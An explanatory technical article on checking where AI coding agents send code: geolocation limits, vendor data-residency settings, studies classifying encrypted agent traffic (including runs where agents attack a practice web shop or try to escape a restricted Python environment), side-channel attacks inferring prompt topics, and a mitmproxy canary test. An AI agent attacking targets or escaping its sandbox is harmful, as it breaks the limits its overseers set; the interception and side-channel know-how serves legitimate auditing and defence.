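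For the peer-reviewed paper *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025), Gamero-Garrido, Singh and colleagues loaded popular websites from 19 EU countries in 2022 and looked for servers in countries that the EU had not approved for data transfers. They used RIPE IPmap, a free database, to find candidates and ran 9,592 traceroutes to them. In 8,214 cases (86%), the reply came back too quickly, by their standard, for the server to be in the listed country, so they dropped the candidate. After further checks, 247 server addresses remained.

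Their standard was stricter than physics requires. They expected a reply to take at least 90% of the average delay to the listed region, which meant 65 ms for the United States, but a server in New York could in principle reply to Dublin in just over 50 ms. They may therefore have dropped some servers that the database had placed correctly. The 86% also isn't a general error rate, because they tested only servers in unusual places, where errors are more common. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 connections and 10 of them go to country X. If the database places those 10 correctly but also wrongly places 2% of the other 990 in country X, the map shows about 30 connections there, and two-thirds of them are errors. An alert for a rare country therefore needs a second check even if the database is usually right.

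### Servers that databases misplace

Anycast means announcing one IP address from many places, so that the network delivers each user's packets to a nearby server. Fewer than 0.1% of addresses use anycast, but Hendriks and colleagues note that these addresses carry a large share of internet traffic. In their list of 13,765 anycast ranges, 3,915 belonged to Google Cloud, 3,096 to Cloudflare and 1,325 to Amazon. Cloudflare had sites in 335 cities and Google Cloud in 103, according to public information. A database that gives one city for an anycast address will be wrong for most users.

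Latency can reveal anycast. If an address replies in 5 ms to a device in Frankfurt and in 5 ms to a device in Singapore, the server would have to be within 500 km of both. No place is that close to both cities, so at least two machines share the address. Finding no such conflict is only weak evidence that an address has a single location, because the method needs measurement devices close to the sites. Hendriks and colleagues used it and found only about 66 sites per Cloudflare range.

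Pings to an anycast address from other cities reach other machines, so they can't show where the developer's code went. Only a measurement from the developer's own workstation tests the right machine, and the network may later route the workstation to another site. A few ping results are therefore worth saving with the capture, as the DNS replies are.

Content-delivery networks get a similar effect with ordinary addresses by giving different DNS answers in different places. In both cases the connection often ends at an edge server, a machine close to the user that decrypts the request. The edge server may answer the request itself or forward it to the vendor's servers on another continent. The workstation's capture shows only the connection to the edge server, so a ping of 4 ms proves that a nearby machine accepted the data but doesn't show where the data went next.

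These services are also hard to locate using geolocation databases. In June 2026, RIPE Atlas began regular IPv6 measurements of popular services, including the content-delivery companies Akamai and Fastly. Marques and Gasser report that the number of physically impossible locations then rose by 15,000–25,000 for every database provider they tested.

A geolocation database can place a cloud server at the provider's head office, because the provider may register a large block of addresses under one postal address and use it in data centres around the world. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues found 31 cases in which RIPE IPmap listed what seemed to be an Amazon server in Canada as being in the United States. They noticed because the servers' reverse DNS names contained `ca-central-1`, Amazon's code for a Canadian region. Amazon and Google publish their address ranges by region, and these lists are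 usually better than a general database for locating a rented server.

Codes in host names can mislead too. Leung and Gasser found a router whose name contained `mct`, the airport code for Muscat in Oman, but its latency placed it in North America. Advertised locations can also be wrong. One website listed a looking glass in London, but the company hosting the looking glass gave its location as Sydney.

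Some address blocks change hands or move, and the registry record may keep the old location. Companies can lease IPv4 addresses, and Beverly and colleagues cite an estimate that about 4% of the address space is on lease. The researchers gave IPXO, a leasing platform, ten African address blocks that latency measurements had placed in Europe or the Asia-Pacific region. IPXO corrected two of the records, customers disputed two more, and IPXO couldn't get confirmation for the other six. An agent's new analytics server could therefore appear to be in a country where neither the vendor nor the server has ever been.

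### Four places that a map merges

The packets leaving a workstation provide direct evidence only about where the connection ends. Even if every test places that endpoint in Frankfurt, the model may run elsewhere, the vendor may store the data in a third place, and the company may be subject to the laws of a different country.

Anthropic's *Data residency* describes a setting, `inference_geo`, that an application can include in each request to limit where the model runs. With the default value, `global`, the model may run in any available region, and with `us` it runs only in the United States. Anthropic's technical reference lists no other values. The setting is inside the encrypted request, so an observer in a German office can't read it, and a connection to a server in Frankfurt doesn't show that the model ran in Germany.

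A region in the host name is also not enough to show where Amazon processes a request. The region in an Amazon Bedrock host name, such as `eu-west-2` for London, is only the one that receives the request, and Bedrock can forward the request to another region. HKU SPACE's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a company that needed Amazon to process its requests in London, "not merely called from London". The workstation would contact the London host name whether or not Bedrock forwarded the request.

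Restricting where Anthropic's model runs doesn't restrict where the company stores the data. A separate workspace setting controls storage, and it also determines where Anthropic converts images and executes code for a request. The Chinese edition of Anthropic's *Data residency* lists the United States as the only storage location and states that customers can't change the location after they create a workspace, though Anthropic may have added regions since.

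OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* also distinguishes data residency, which is where data is stored, from inference residency, which is where the model runs. OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) lists ten places where data can be stored, including Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates. An update from January 2026 lets eligible business customers choose where the model runs, but only between the United States and Europe. A company in Tokyo could therefore store its data in Japan while the model processed it on another continent. These options cover only certain customers and content, so a company that uses Codex has to check whether its contract includes them for Codex.

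An agent's data can be split further, among servers run by different companies. Customers who use agents on Anthropic's platform can keep the agents' tools and files on their own servers, but Anthropic still stores the contents of any attached memory and copies them to the customer's server for each session. Connected services such as Slack or Google Drive process data on their own infrastructure, which the setting described in Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* doesn't control.

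These documents are the vendors' own descriptions, and a customer can't confirm them with a packet capture. A contract makes a vendor's promises about location enforceable, and an independent auditor can check whether the vendor keeps them. Both are better evidence than repeated pings of where the model runs or where the data is stored.

A government can sometimes demand data stored in another country. According to *Unlock Data Flows Within Europe*, an article from the policy institute CEPA, the US CLOUD Act allows the American government to seek data that US cloud companies store anywhere in the world, although such requests face legal challenges. Data on an American company's server in Frankfurt may therefore be subject to both German and US demands. Similarly, the Chinese coding agent ZCode uploaded data to Alibaba Cloud servers outside China, but the servers' location doesn't settle whether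 Chinese authorities could demand that data.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) permits transfers of personal data to countries whose protection the European Commission considers adequate, and requires another legal basis for transfers elsewhere. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues note that the EU had no general approval for transfers to the United States when they collected their data in 2022. In July 2023, the Commission approved transfers to US companies that join a new privacy framework. The legal status of a connection from Paris to a server in Virginia could therefore change while its addresses and byte counts stayed the same.

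Chambers' *Information Technology 2026* (2026), a legal guide, explains that these rules treat AI companies like any others and names the Chinese company DeepSeek as the clearest test case. The rules apply only to personal data, so they would cover a test database of customers but may not cover a source file with no information about people. Someone who alleges a breach therefore has to know what the agent sent as well as where.

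The table lists claims that people might make from a map of an agent's traffic, with the evidence that each would need.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "The server isn't in Singapore." | One round trip from a known place that is too short for Singapore, with no proxy or edge server answering in its place |
| "The agent connected to a server in Singapore." | A short round trip from a device in or near Singapore, and tests that rule out anycast |
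| "The agent sent our code to a company in country X." | Proof that the traffic contained code, and the identity of the customer who controls the server; the owner of the address block may only be the landlord |
| "The model processed our code in the EU." | The vendor's setting for where the model runs, a contract that covers the agent, and ideally an audit |
| "The vendor stores our code in the EU." | The storage setting and contract, including backups, logs and connected services |
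| "Our code never left the country." | Evidence for the connection, the model and storage together, including any forwarding after the edge server |
| "The government of country X can demand the data." | The vendor's legal structure, the companies that hold the data for it, and the relevant law; the EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to disclose which jurisdictions can reach their infrastructure |
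| "The transfer broke the GDPR." | Personal data in the traffic, the recipient's identity and country, and the absence of a valid legal basis on that date |

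## What packet sizes and timing add

Two connections to the same server can carry the same number of bytes but differ in packet sizes and timing. A client uploading an archive sends thousands of full-size packets in a row, while an agent making forty model calls alternates between uploads, pauses and streamed replies. Encrypted-traffic classification uses these patterns to infer what a program is doing without decrypting its traffic. In published tests, it often recognises broad kinds of activity but is much weaker at finding rare misuse.

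### From packets to a prediction

The method starts by reducing each packet to three values: its time, direction and size. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, use 1 for a packet that leaves the user's machine and −1 for one that arrives. With made-up numbers, a small model call might begin like this:

| Time (seconds) | Direction | Size (bytes) |
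|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | 1 | 1,500 |
| 0.000 | 1 | 1,500 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 640 |
| 1.840 | −1 | 210 |
| 1.851 | −1 | 198 |
| 1.860 | −1 | 224 |

The client sends a request in three packets, waits almost two seconds and then receives the first pieces of a streamed reply.

Captures vary in length, but most classifiers need an input of fixed size. Zhang and colleagues divide each capture into 1,800 equal time windows and count the packets and bytes in each direction, which gives 7,200 numbers. FlowLens keeps only four values per flow: the packet count, the total bytes, the median gap between packets and the duration. Deep Fingerprinting, a method for recognising websites, uses only the directions of the first 5,000 packets.

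Researchers then collect captures of known activities, label them and train a classifier, a program that adjusts its parameters until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. They test it on captures held back from training. Three measures matter when the target is rare. Recall is the share of target cases the classifier finds. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct.

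### Why an agent leaves a rhythm

Nguyen and colleagues ran a model on their own server, where they could read the traffic, and found four stages in a conversation with a single prompt. The client and server set up the connection, the client uploads the prompt, the server processes it while almost no data moves, and then the response arrives. Encrypted traffic from cloud services had the same structure. In streamed text, the median gap between bursts of packets was 10 ms. The gaps between the largest bursts were similar over Ethernet, Wi-Fi and 5G, so they mostly reflect the service rather than the user's connection.

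With every model call, an agent uploads a request, waits and receives a response, and it runs its tools between calls. Reading a local file takes almost no time and produces no traffic, so the next upload follows quickly. A slow test suite may leave a minute without traffic, and `npm install` starts a series of downloads from another host. When Li and colleagues lined up their captures with the agents' session logs, they saw bursts of traffic near the start of each new step.

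A side upload doesn't have to follow this pattern. The client may send many megabytes without a pause and get no streamed answer. A developer can look for this by eye in a traffic capture, but the studies described here did not test whether a classifier could detect it.

### What 13 methods recovered from agent traffic

Li and colleagues built ANT, their dataset of 3,114 agent runs, to test how much of an agent's activity these patterns give away. The runs cover 20 tasks and produced 276,417 flows and 104 GB of traffic. The agents were Claude Code, which the researchers paired with three different models, Codex and Qwen Code. Each task ran in its own network namespace while the researchers' system recorded the packets and logged every model call and tool call. The tasks fall into five scenarios:

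| Scenario | Example task | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Programming and data analysis | Fix a reported bug in a real repository | 516 |
| General questions | Combine facts from several web pages | 1,014 |
| Scientific evidence | Check a claim against research papers | 853 |
| Operating applications | Make bookings through a local assistant | 315 |
| Cybersecurity misuse | Attack a practice web shop | 416 |

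The researchers tried 13 existing methods, five of which classify individual flows and then combine the predictions for a run, while the other eight classify the whole run at once. They masked IP addresses for all 13 so that a classifier couldn't memorise which server went with which task. The scores therefore reflect only packet headers, sizes, directions and timing. A company's monitor would also have the destinations, so it might do better.

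The last column of the table gives the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer in the test set.

| Question | Test cases | Methods | Accuracy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the run malicious? | 209 runs | 13 | 0.904–0.981 | 0.904 |
| Which of five scenarios is it? | 209 runs | 13 | 0.431–0.727 | 0.344 |
| Which of 47 kinds of action is it? | 2,101 segments | 8 | 0.355–0.462 | 0.251 |

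The first row is less impressive when compared with the last column. The test set had 189 benign runs and only 20 malicious ones, so a rule that labels every run benign is right 90.4% of the time but finds none of the malicious ones. One method, AWF, had the same accuracy. It found 3 of the 20 malicious runs, and its accuracy implies that it also flagged 3 benign ones. Seven of the 13 methods had a recall below 0.50. Deep Fingerprinting did far better, finding 17 of the 20 malicious runs with 2 false alarms.

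Recall depended heavily on the type of misuse. Four methods found nearly all the agent's attacks on Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable web application, but none of the runs from the other two tasks, which were writing code for known attack techniques and trying to break out of a restricted Python environment.

A web attack consists of network activity, in which the agent scans the target for pages and sends it many requests, for example to try SQL injection (entering database commands into a web form). An agent that writes malware makes the same kind of model calls as one that writes an ordinary program, and encryption hides the code that would distinguish them. Li and colleagues report that mainly repetition remains visible, in the form of more attempts to get around restrictions, more model calls and more changes of strategy. Four other methods, including Tik-Tok, which uses packet timing,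 did relatively well on all three tasks. The traffic therefore does contain some trace of the difference, though a faint one, much as with the behavioural twins that Canale and Soulis built to match their agents.

The test conditions may also have made the problem easier than it would be in a company. The 3,114 runs cover only 659 distinct task instances, so each instance ran nearly five times on average. The researchers split the runs at random into training and test sets within each task, so a classifier may have been tested on the same bug or question it was trained on. All the web attacks targeted one application, Juice Shop, so a high score may partly reflect the particular traffic it produces. A bigger limitation for someone worried about leaks is that none of the three misuse tasks involved an agent leaking its own user's code.

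### Recognising the task and the action

The best method, NetMamba, identified the correct scenario in 72.7% of runs, about twice the accuracy of always guessing "general questions". Most of the confusion was between general questions and scientific evidence. Across all 13 methods, 35.1% of scientific evidence runs were classified as general questions, and 22.8% of general question runs were classified as scientific evidence. In both scenarios the agent searches, reads and writes an answer, and model calls make up a similar share of the traffic.

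Some of this difficulty comes from the categories themselves rather than the encryption. Li and colleagues also compared tasks using only the actions recorded in the session logs, and found that two tasks from the same scenario had a mix of actions only about 15% more alike than two tasks from different scenarios. Some of these scenarios would therefore be hard to tell apart even with a complete list of actions.

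Model calls were the most informative part of the traffic. Retraining eight of the methods on model calls alone raised average accuracy by 5.6 percentage points compared with the full traffic, and removing the model calls lowered it by 4.3 points. The remaining traffic still gave accuracies of 0.392 to 0.627, so changing how an agent communicates with its model would not hide everything.

Recognising single actions was harder. The researchers cut each run into segments at the times in the session log, had a DeepSeek model describe each segment, and sorted the 3,295 different descriptions into 47 groups such as "search" and "file reading". The methods did well mainly on common groups. The ten most frequent made up 72% of the test segments but at least 91% of each method's correct answers. Of 204 segments in which the agent fetched a page, the methods labelled 37 as searches.

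The groups are somewhat arbitrary. Repeating the grouping from a different random starting point gave only moderate agreement, about 0.51 on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Some of the errors may therefore come from unclear boundaries between groups. None of the 47 group names refers to uploading a file, so this part of the test doesn't show whether a classifier could detect a side upload either.

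### When nearly every run is harmless

Deep Fingerprinting's alerts would probably be less reliable in most companies than in the test, where 17 of 19 were correct. About one test run in ten was malicious, and the share in most companies is probably far smaller, so more of the alerts would be false.

Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 is malicious and a company's developers start 100,000 runs. Then 100 runs are malicious and 99,900 are harmless. With a recall of 0.85, the classifier finds 85 of the malicious runs. With a false-positive rate of 0.011, it also flags about 1,099 harmless ones. Only 85 of 1,184 alerts, or about 7%, are correct. In general, if *m* is the share of malicious runs, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate:

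**precision = *rm* / (*rm* + *f*(1 − *m*))**

The false-positive rate in this calculation is based on only two false positives in 189 runs, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends from about 0.13% to 3.8%. The table shows how much this uncertainty affects the result when recall is held at 0.85.

| Share of malicious runs | Precision at the measured rate | Precision across the interval |
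|---|---|---|
| 20 in 209, as in the test | 89% | 70–99% |
| 1 in 100 | 44% | 18–87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 2–40% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.2–6% |

The recall is uncertain too, since it comes from 20 runs, but this affects the result much less.

Five of the methods raised no false alarms in 189 harmless runs, but that result is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.6%, and these methods found at most 30% of the malicious runs. If 1 run in 1,000 is malicious, Deep Fingerprinting would need a false-positive rate of about 0.085% for half of its alerts to be correct. To show a rate that low, researchers would need to test roughly 3,500 harmless runs without a single false alarm. Until they do, a classifier like this could help an analyst decide which runs to look at first, but an alert rule would also need other evidence.

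### Identifying a hosted agent

Zhang and colleagues asked whether an observer, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can tell which agent somebody is using. Their attack, AgentPrint, targets GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users create for tasks such as drawing diagrams or searching medical literature.

The researchers needed prompts that would make each agent do its specialized task, because an email-writing agent that answers a casual health question behaves like any chatbot. They asked each agent to describe its functions and write prompts that would use them, then corrected those prompts by hand. They recorded the resulting traffic and trained a neural network on the 7,200 numbers from each capture.

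AgentPrint told 50 agents apart with 86.7% accuracy and an F1-score of 0.866. The F1-score combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1. AgentPrint also sorted the agents' behaviour into five types with 94.1% accuracy. These figures come from a closed-world test, in which the user only uses agents that the observer has trained on. In an open-world test, where users could also choose unfamiliar agents, the median F1-score stayed above 0.80.

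An observer who monitors someone's traffic for long enough could also infer what kind of work they do. The researchers linked agents to the work activities of 923 occupations, grouped the occupations into 12 categories, and predicted each user's category from the agents they used. The right category was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time for simulated users in occupations where language models are most useful, and 69.1% of the time for 49 real participants, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants' results came from their preferences among agents, not from long-term captures of their traffic, so the study doesn't show that an internet provider could do this in practice.

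Several conditions made the observer's task easier. The prompts always triggered the agent's main function, the user spoke to one agent at a time, and other web activity did not interfere. The 50 agents are also a tiny part of the 755,297 GPTs that existed in October 2024.

The results apply only partly to coding agents that run on a workstation. OpenAI's servers run the tools that a GPT uses, so the user's connection shows only the delays and the output. Claude Code or Codex runs its tools locally, which adds flows to other servers and might make the agent easier to recognise. However, the host name usually identifies Claude Code, so an observer rarely needs a neural network. AgentPrint is more useful where many agents share a host name, as they do on `chatgpt.com`.

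### Inferring the topic of a prompt

An observer may be able to learn something about the conversation itself from packet sizes and timing. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether those of a streamed reply reveal the topic of the question. Encryption adds a nearly constant number of bytes to each piece of the reply, so a longer word produces a longer encrypted piece. In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky used this to work out the length of each token and trained a language model to guess the reply from those lengths. Whisper Leak predicts only the topic, but it also works to some extent when a service sends several tokens together.

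The researchers chose one sensitive topic, whether money laundering is legal, and wrote 100 versions of the question. They sent each version 100 times to 28 models, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. The classifier had to recognise the topic in versions it hadn't seen in training.

For 17 of the 28 models, McDonald and Bar Or project a precision of 100% at a recall of 20%, even if only one conversation in about 10,000 is on the topic. An observer would miss four out of five conversations on the topic but would hardly ever flag a conversation about something else.

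The test behind this projection was too small to establish the true precision, the same problem as with ANT's false-positive rate. The published figures fit a test with about 2,300 unrelated questions. For four models, the projected precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when recall rises to 50%, which is what a single false alarm among 2,300 would produce. A precision of 100% therefore means no false alarms in about 2,300 questions. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic, that result is compatible with a true precision below 2%. The true figure may be much higher, and eight models had no false alarms even at 50% recall. McDonald and Bar Or themselves recommend a conservative reading.

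They also tested three countermeasures on GPT-4o-mini, which proved hard to protect. The score in the table summarises precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and random guessing about 50%.

| Countermeasure | What it changes | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each piece of the reply | 97.5% | 92.9% |
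| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | Adds fake packets, for two to three times the traffic | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The padding figures come from real traffic, while the researchers simulated the other two by altering existing captures. Batching worked much better for most of the other models they tried.

After McDonald and Bar Or warned the providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft used random padding. Some providers declined to act and others never replied. The results for all 28 models predate these fixes. The researchers judged that padding probably weakens the attack enough that it poses no practical risk for now, although better classifiers could change that.

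Li and colleagues cite *NetEcho*, a more recent attack from 2025 that aims to recover the text of both prompts and replies from encrypted streams. Their own captures include Codex traffic from after OpenAI introduced padding, and some methods could still recognise the type of task. But they don't give separate results for each vendor, so the effect of padding on Codex is unknown. Padding should matter less for a method such as Deep Fingerprinting, which doesn't use packet sizes, because the client still uploads, waits and receives a reply in the same order.

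### Why the files stay hidden

ANT, AgentPrint and Whisper Leak identify a type of activity, an agent or a topic, but they do not reveal which files left the workstation. This is partly because prompts and replies travel differently. The model's reply arrives in many small pieces, each with a size and arrival time that the observer can use. The client sends the prompt all at once, and TCP cuts it into packets that are all the maximum size except the last, so only the last packet's length is informative.

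Two different 12 KB source files therefore look the same, at about nine packets each, and both normally travel inside a larger request.

With a side upload, an observer who already has a copy of the file could compare its size with the size of the transfer. A close match would be a reason to investigate, but someone would have to read the request to confirm which file was sent.

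## Checking an inference by decrypting your own traffic

Developers can confirm which files an agent sent by reading its requests with an interception proxy on their own machines. The clearest test is to plant canaries, which are unique, harmless strings, in the files of a test repository. If a canary appears in a request, the content around it left the machine.

### How the proxy reads a request

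TLS relies on certificate authorities, organisations whose signature on a certificate vouches that a server owns its host name. A program normally accepts a server only if an authority on its list has signed the server's certificate. An interception proxy creates a private authority on the developer's machine, and the developer adds it to the list. The documentation of mitmproxy, a free interception proxy, describes what happens next. For a model call from Claude Code, the steps are:

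1. Claude Code asks the proxy to open a connection to `api.anthropic.com` on port 443. An ordinary proxy would now pass encrypted data in both directions without being able to read it.
2. Claude Code starts a TLS handshake and sends the host name in the SNI. The proxy pauses this handshake.
3. The proxy opens its own TLS connection to the real server and reads the server's certificate.
4. The proxy makes a certificate with the same host names, signs it with the private authority and presents it to Claude Code, which accepts it.
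5. Claude Code sends its request. The proxy decrypts and records it, then encrypts it again for the server.

This produces two TLS sessions, one on each side of the proxy, and the request is readable between them. The server doesn't have to cooperate. McCanna points out that the same technique is an attack when used on a network the user doesn't control, and a debugging method when used on their own machine.

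Anyone who copies the private certificate authority's key could impersonate any website to a program that trusts that authority, so it is safer to make only the agent trust it than the whole system. McCanna does this for Claude Code by setting the variable `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` for one process. For Codex, the variable is `CODEX_CA_CERTIFICATE`, which covers web requests, login and WebSocket connections, according to OpenAI's *Environment variables*. If an agent has no such setting, the developer has to add the certificate to the operating system's store and should remove it after the test.

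### Setting up the log

The script below makes mitmproxy write one numbered line per request, with the method, host, path, status and size. It also saves each request's body under the same number.

```python
from itertools import count
from pathlib import Path

Path("bodies").mkdir(exist_ok=True)
numbers = count(1)

def save(flow, status, size, body):
    n = next(numbers)
    Path(f"bodies/{n}").write_bytes(body)
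    r = flow.request
    with open("log.tsv", "a") as log:
        print(n, r.method, r.pretty_host, r.path, status, size,
              sep="\t", file=log)

def save_http(flow, status):
    r = flow.request
    save(flow, status, len(r.raw_content or b""),
         r.get_content(strict=False) or b"")

def response(flow):
    save_http(flow, flow.response.status_code)

def error(flow):
    save_http(flow, "error")

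def websocket_message(flow):
    m = flow.websocket.messages[-1]
    if m.from_client:
        save(flow, "websocket", len(m.content), m.content)
```

mitmproxy's *Event Hooks* explains that every request ends in either a response or an error, so a script that handled only responses would leave out failed uploads. WebSocket messages need their own function because many of them share one HTTP request. Without it, the log would miss most of Codex's model calls.

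With the script saved as `log.py`, the test takes six steps:

1. Run `mitmdump`, the command-line version of mitmproxy, once and stop it. This creates the private authority in `~/.mitmproxy`.
2. Create a throwaway repository that contains the markers described below and no real code or credentials.
3. In an empty folder outside the repository, start `mitmdump --listen-host 127.0.0.1 -s log.py`. Without the first option, the proxy also accepts connections from other machines.
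4. Send a test marker with `curl --proxy 127.0.0.1:8080 --cacert ~/.mitmproxy/mitmproxy-ca-cert.pem -d CANARY-TEST https://example.com/` and check that it appears in the `bodies` folder.
5. In a second terminal, start the agent with the proxy settings for that process only:

```
HTTPS_PROXY=http://127.0.0.1:8080 \
NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS=$HOME/.mitmproxy/mitmproxy-ca-cert.pem \
claude
```

6. Give the agent its task. Leave the proxy running for several minutes after the last reply, because a client may upload in the background, then search with `grep -rl CANARY bodies`.

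The path in the log distinguishes model calls from other requests to the same host. A request to `api.anthropic.com` with the path `/v1/messages` is a model call. The blocklist check before a web fetch also goes to that host, so the host name alone isn't enough to identify a model call.

The capture is sensitive. McCanna warns that a full transcript contains the token that gives access to the user's account. The script doesn't save headers, where that token normally sits, but a login request can carry credentials in its body. Logging in before the capture starts avoids recording that request, and the files are best deleted when the test is over.

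### Three markers and what they separate

Suppose the test repository has a rounding bug in `src/price.py`. The developer plants three markers:

- A task marker, such as `CANARY-TASK-K7Q2XM`, goes in `src/price.py`.
- An unopened marker goes in `notes/draft.txt`, and the prompt tells the agent to open nothing except `src/price.py`.
- A history marker goes in a file that the developer commits and then deletes in the next commit, so it exists only in old git history.

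The table shows which markers should appear in the captured requests.

| What happens | Task marker | Unopened marker | History marker | Same repository, no task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model calls | Yes | No | No | None |
| The agent reads broadly, despite the instruction | Yes | Yes | No, unless it also reads old commits | None, if it reads nothing |
| The client uploads the current files | Yes | Yes | No | Task and unopened |
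| The client uploads the repository with its history | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three |

When the agent has a task, the same markers can appear in the traffic whether the agent read many files or the client uploaded the current files. A run without a task can distinguish the two. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) describes such a run, in which the prompt asked the agent to reply "OK" and read nothing. If the marker in the unopened file still leaves the machine, and the agent's transcript shows no file access, the client must have sent it separately.

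The request that contains a marker also indicates how the material was sent. If the agent read broadly, the unopened marker appears in a model call, next to the command that printed it. If the client uploaded the material separately, the marker appears in a request with a different path and often a different host. If the task marker appears in both kinds of request, the client is sending that material twice.

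Where the markers sit in the repository affects the result. Speedscale's *Peeking Under the Hood of Cursor's API Calls* describes traffic from mid-2025 in which Cursor sent the first 4K of selected files, along with the project's directory structure and git status. A marker further down a file would have been missed, and a marker in a file name would have been sent even if the file's contents were not. Each marker should therefore go in the first few lines of its file. A second marker at the end would show whether the whole file was sent. The marker in the unopened file also needs its own line, with no words the agent might search for, because a project-wide search prints every matching line.

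Two more markers are useful if the concern is passwords. One goes in a file that git ignores, because developers usually keep `.env` files out of git. The other has the format of a real access key, because a client might remove strings that look like keys. The test secrets in cereblab's repository had neither property, so cereblab makes no claim about ignored files or key-shaped strings.

### Changing settings and repeating the test

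A third run can test a setting, such as an opt-out from model training. Only that setting should differ from the earlier runs, which can be hard to ensure. A commenter on cereblab's page reported that Grok Build ignored two options in its configuration file, then withdrew the claim. Environment variables on the test machine had been overriding the file. Testers can avoid this mistake by starting from a clean environment and checking which values the client actually uses.

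Every run needs a new repository and new markers. Otherwise, a client that deduplicates its uploads may skip files it has already sent, and the second run will wrongly suggest that it doesn't upload them.

Repeating the test helps if the client uploads only in some sessions. If each session independently has a probability *p* of including an upload, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Five runs have a 3% chance of missing an upload that happens in half of all sessions, and a 59% chance of missing one that happens in a tenth of them. Reducing that 59% to 5% takes 29 runs. The formula doesn't apply if the vendor has turned uploads on for only some accounts, because every run from the same account then has the same result. Varying the repository also helps, since a client may handle large projects differently from small ones.

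### Traffic that goes around the proxy

Software can ignore the `HTTPS_PROXY` variable. Node.js, which runs many command-line tools written in JavaScript, uses it in built-in network functions only if the user turns this on. Anthropic's *Network proxy* warns that some of the desktop app's traffic doesn't go through the configured proxy. Codex has started its MCP servers with most environment variables removed, including the ones for the proxy and the certificate.

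A developer can detect this by running a packet capture at the same time. Any connection from the agent or its child processes that doesn't go to the proxy is a bypass, and the capture still shows its destination, size and timing. If the agent runs in a network namespace whose only exit is the proxy, such connections fail, and the capture shows the attempts.

The other remedy is mitmproxy's local capture mode, which redirects a program's connections even if the program ignores proxy settings. *Intercepting Linux Applications* (Hils, Micheletti and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works on Linux, where a small eBPF program reroutes new connections from processes with chosen names. The command `mitmdump --mode local:claude,git,curl` selects three programs, and `--mode local` selects all of them. The mode needs Linux 6.8 or later, doesn't work in WSL and doesn't capture traffic from most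 containers. The redirected programs still have to trust mitmproxy's certificate, and a `git push` over SSH stays unreadable because SSH has its own encryption.

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) can cause a problem for redirected connections because it hides the host name, which the proxy needs to make its certificate. Mitmproxy removes the ECH keys from DNS replies that pass through it, so the client sends the name in readable form (Jain and Hils, 2024, *Mitmproxy 11*).

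### Clients that reject the certificate

An app that uses certificate pinning accepts only certificates that are on its own list or come from an issuer it expects (Vuorinen, 2022, *Bypassing Bad Certificate Pinning using mitmproxy*). It rejects the proxy's certificate and closes the connection before sending the request. According to mitmproxy's *About Certificates*, reading pinned traffic requires modifying the app.

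Claude Code and Codex both document support for companies that inspect traffic, and cereblab found that Grok Build accepted the proxy's certificate. Pinning is therefore more likely to affect a single host than the whole agent. If a client pins only its upload server, the upload fails while the agent carries on working, and the absence of a marker in the log could mislead a tester. mitmproxy's event log does record the failed handshake, with the server's name or address. The failure may only mean that this part of the client uses another certificate list, so the trust settings are worth checking first.

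If the failures continue, the developer can exempt the host with the `ignore_hosts` option, which mitmproxy's *Ignoring Domains* describes. The proxy then passes the connection through without decrypting it, so the upload can go ahead, and the developer can still measure its size with a packet capture.

### Markers that a text search misses

Decrypted traffic isn't always readable text. Cursor sent its prompts through gRPC, a system for calls between programs that usually packs data in a binary format called Protocol Buffers. This format stores text unchanged, so a search can still find a marker. But it replaces field names with numbers, so Speedscale had to infer each field's purpose from its values. A client can also compress individual gRPC messages, and the script above doesn't decompress them.

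Compression is the most common reason for a false negative. The script reverses HTTP's own compression, but if the client sends an archive, the body stays compressed and a search for `CANARY` finds nothing. Every large body therefore needs checking with the `file` command, which is available on Linux and macOS and recognises most archive formats from their first bytes. A git bundle, which packs a repository and its history into a single file, can be unpacked with `git clone`. The history marker won't be in the checked-out files, but `git log --all -p` prints the old changes that contain it. This is how cereblab recovered a file that Grok Build's agent had never opened.

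The agent may split a large archive across several requests, in which case the developer has to join the pieces in order before decompressing them. Keeping the test repository small usually avoids this. mitmproxy's option for streaming large bodies should stay off, because the proxy doesn't save the bodies it streams.

If the client encrypts an archive before sending it, as ZCode did, the proxy shows the archive only as ciphertext. The host, path, status, time and size remain readable, and the developer can use the size to test whether the upload includes a particular file. The developer adds 20 MB of random data, which doesn't compress, to a file the agent has no reason to open. If the encrypted upload grows by about 20 MB in the next run, it very probably contains that file. The client may also briefly leave an unencrypted copy on disk before sending the archive.

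### Behaviour that the server controls

Some clients fetch their feature settings from the vendor's server at startup, so the same version can upload a repository one day and not the next. xAI turned off Grok Build's repository upload this way after cereblab published its findings.

Adding `-w session.flow` to the `mitmdump` command saves complete exchanges, including the server's instructions to the client, though it also saves the account token. In cereblab's capture, a settings response contained `"trace_upload_enabled": true`. If that value changes between two runs, the developer knows that the client's instructions changed, even if neither run included an upload. Recording the program's version and hash, the account type and the date also helps the developer compare runs.

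### What a negative result means

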